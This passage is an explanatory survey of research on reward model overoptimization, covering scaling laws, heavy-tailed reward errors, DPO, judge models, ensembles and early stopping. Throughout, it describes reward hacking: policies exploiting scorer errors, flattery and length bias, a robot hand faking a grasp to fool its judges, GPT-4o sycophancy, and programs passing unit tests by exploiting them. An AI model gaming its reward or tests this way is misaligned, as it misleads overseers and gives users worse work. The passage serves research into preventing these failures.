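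Scores on single prompts are less regular than these averages. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten responses, the one ranked highest by a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The top response of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

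Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

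Random error in a score isn't enough to explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

$$\text{gain in quality}=\text{gain in score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Quality improves less than the score does, but selecting for a higher score never lowers quality.

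Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, even at lengths where the extra words only annoy the reader. The same can happen with any learned preference, including one for flattery. The error is then no longer independent of quality, because the features that raise the score also lower the quality.

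*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how much depends on this independence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper proves that if quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality and *light-tailed*, then weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. Light-tailed means that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

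Selecting for high scores can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from theirs, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for responses with a quality above 1 or below −1, but the rest get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then over a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error as from an excellent response. Selecting for very high scores therefore almost always finds responses whose quality is at most 1.

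If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, even a strong KL penalty may not help. Suppose this chance is $t^{-3}$, so one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by more than 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead writes responses with errors above a million once in every 100,000 also gains more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The rest of its responses are the same as before, so quality hardly changes. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

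Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would have risen by less than 0.03. Neither test rules out a rarer and larger error, but a run with a few hundred thousand samples is unlikely to include a one-in-a-billion mistake. Ordinary errors that depend on quality more likely caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and Kwa and colleagues explain it the same way.

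### The same pattern with DPO and with judge models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. With a weak penalty, the largest models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

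Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the fit is good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls, but weak evidence for that particular formula.

The DPO loss doesn't stop the policy from writing responses that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues describe a prompt with three possible responses. One annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and no one saw C. The loss depends only on A and B, and it is lowest when training has changed their probabilities by the same factor. If A and B began equally likely, a policy that splits its responses evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always writes C. Adding a length penalty changed which distances from the starting policy gave good results, but quality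 still fell at large distances.

A judge model can be overoptimized too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to train policies to write stories. Small judge models labeled the pairs of stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. In one run, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point gap means the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy at its peak about 85% of the time.

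Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With judges that reason before answering, the two smallest story-writing policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but these experiments don't show why the peak moved. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could.

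### How much optimization the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), proposed one. They treat a policy as choosing from a large set of possible responses whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

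$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of those. $K$ sets a limit because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't choose very selectively.

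The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If $pM$ is 1,000, the data supports about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as much data supports about 14.5 nats and a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations. Beyond that divergence, the theory rules out further gains but doesn't imply that quality must fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with best-of-$n$, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The 0.2-point gap is little evidence for the square root over $\log M$, which fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when labels were noisy. The square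 root had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies.

These tests support the claim that each extra comparison adds less than the one before. They are weaker evidence about when to stop, because they measured the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurred. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so 7.6 nats can't be taken as a safe limit for PPO.

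### Stopping early

Stopping at the right time avoids the fall, and the exact time matters little near the peak. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, stopping at half the optimal KL divergence keeps 95% of the maximum gain, stopping at twice the optimum keeps 92%, and stopping at four times the optimum keeps only 61%.

The peak is hard to find because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. A developer needs another measure of quality, such as people comparing samples from successive versions of the policy. A stronger KL penalty can keep the policy from going past the peak, but it may also keep the policy from reaching it. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the highest gold rating was about 378 with $\lambda=0.1$ and at least 1,122 with $\lambda=0.002$. Those runs were short, and the weakest penalty might have done worse in a longer one.

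### Reward model ensembles

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust scores that differ between them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of their linear heads and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

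Suppose the five reward models all give an ordinary response a score of 1, but give a bad one scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The bad response has a mean of 1.6, so averaging favours it. Two more conservative rules favour the ordinary response. Taking the lowest score gives the bad response 0 and the ordinary one 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives the bad response 0.08, because its variance is 3.04, and leaves the ordinary one at 1.

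Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimization with either conservative rule, but they did see it with the mean when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

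Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The conservative rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, $\lambda=0.01$, which barely lowered performance. A single reward model needed $\lambda=0.2$, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Five reward models take up to five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a smaller design, a single network with three linear heads. Policies trained against it with PPO reached gold scores similar to those of policies trained against three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce memory and computation, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one.

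Ensembles work well against random label errors, because each member can make different mistakes in response to them, but less well against errors that all the members share. If annotators preferred longer answers, every reward model in the ensemble will learn to prefer them, and even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors.

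### Fresh labels on current responses

A developer can pause training, have people compare the policy's current responses, and train a new reward model on the results. If the policy has started to produce confident nonsense, the annotators can now reject it.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of $d/k$ each, with a new reward model for every round, and assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The total gain is

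$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

At the peak in the earlier example, two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30, and four would raise it to 3.24. According to the formula, the gain keeps growing without limit as rounds are added, which can't be true. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when rounds become too short, but they didn't test it. The formula also leaves out the cost of labels, which rises with every round unless each round uses fewer labels.

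The new labels have to come from a better source than the scorer the policy is exploiting. In Raychev and colleagues' work, a judge labeled fresh pairs throughout training, but the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 because the judge never changed. Fresh human labels can correct a reward model's mistakes, but they can't correct a bias the annotators share.

### Bounded and combined scores

Capping the score limits how much any one mistake can raise it. In the example with good, ordinary and bad responses, suppose the developer caps scores at 2. At $\lambda=0.5$, bad responses make up about 0.4% of the best policy instead of 64.5%, and the average true reward is 1.44 instead of 0.51. Even with an extremely small $\lambda$, bad responses never exceed 1%, because good responses get the same score and were a hundred times as common before optimization.

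The cap works so well here because it happens to equal the highest true reward. If some responses deserved a 4, the policy would have no reason to prefer them to those that deserved a 2. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also can't help when the scoring error lies within the permitted range. For example, a unit test gives at most 1, and a program that exploits the test gets the same 1 as a correct program.

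A second score can help if it catches what the first one misses, but the result depends on how the two are combined. Suppose the first scorer gives a bad response 5 and a good one 2, while a second scorer correctly gives the bad response 0 and agrees with the first on everything else. The bad response averages 2.5, still above the good response's 2. Taking the lower of the two scores gives the bad response 0 and removes the incentive to produce it, but it also lets either scorer block a good response by mistake. Adding a score can even do harm, as it did when OpenAI's new signal from users' ratings weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy in GPT-4o.

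### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

Nearly all the numbers above come from experiments in which a model stands in for the human. Using a model allows thousands of measurements that would be too expensive with people, but it probably makes the proxies look better than they are. A gold model and its proxies often come from the same family and learned from similar text. When both overrate the same bad response, the experiment counts it as good. Gao and colleagues mention this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people.

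The gold model can also become unreliable as the policy changes. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but that doesn't measure its accuracy on stories from a heavily trained policy. In one of the runs it rated highly, 94% of the policy's stories at the peak began with the same line. Most readers would surely object to the repetition by the third story, but the judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect it.

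The choice of gold model may also affect comparisons between methods. In one study, judges that answered without reasoning trained better policies than reasoning judges in seven of eight comparisons, according to a gold judge that also answered without reasoning. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge in only 42. With so few pairs, that result is compatible with either a real advantage or none.

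A gold model that predicted every human label perfectly would still not capture the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Because the hand fooled the people judging it, a gold model that predicted their labels would also have scored it highly.

In OpenAI's best-of-$N$ test on summaries, human labelers' ratings also peaked and then declined, so the pattern doesn't depend on synthetic judges. Developers can therefore expect a peak when they train against a learned reward model, but they can't use a formula fitted to a gold model to calculate how many nats away it is for their own annotators, prompts and policy. They have to find it by having people judge the policy's current outputs.
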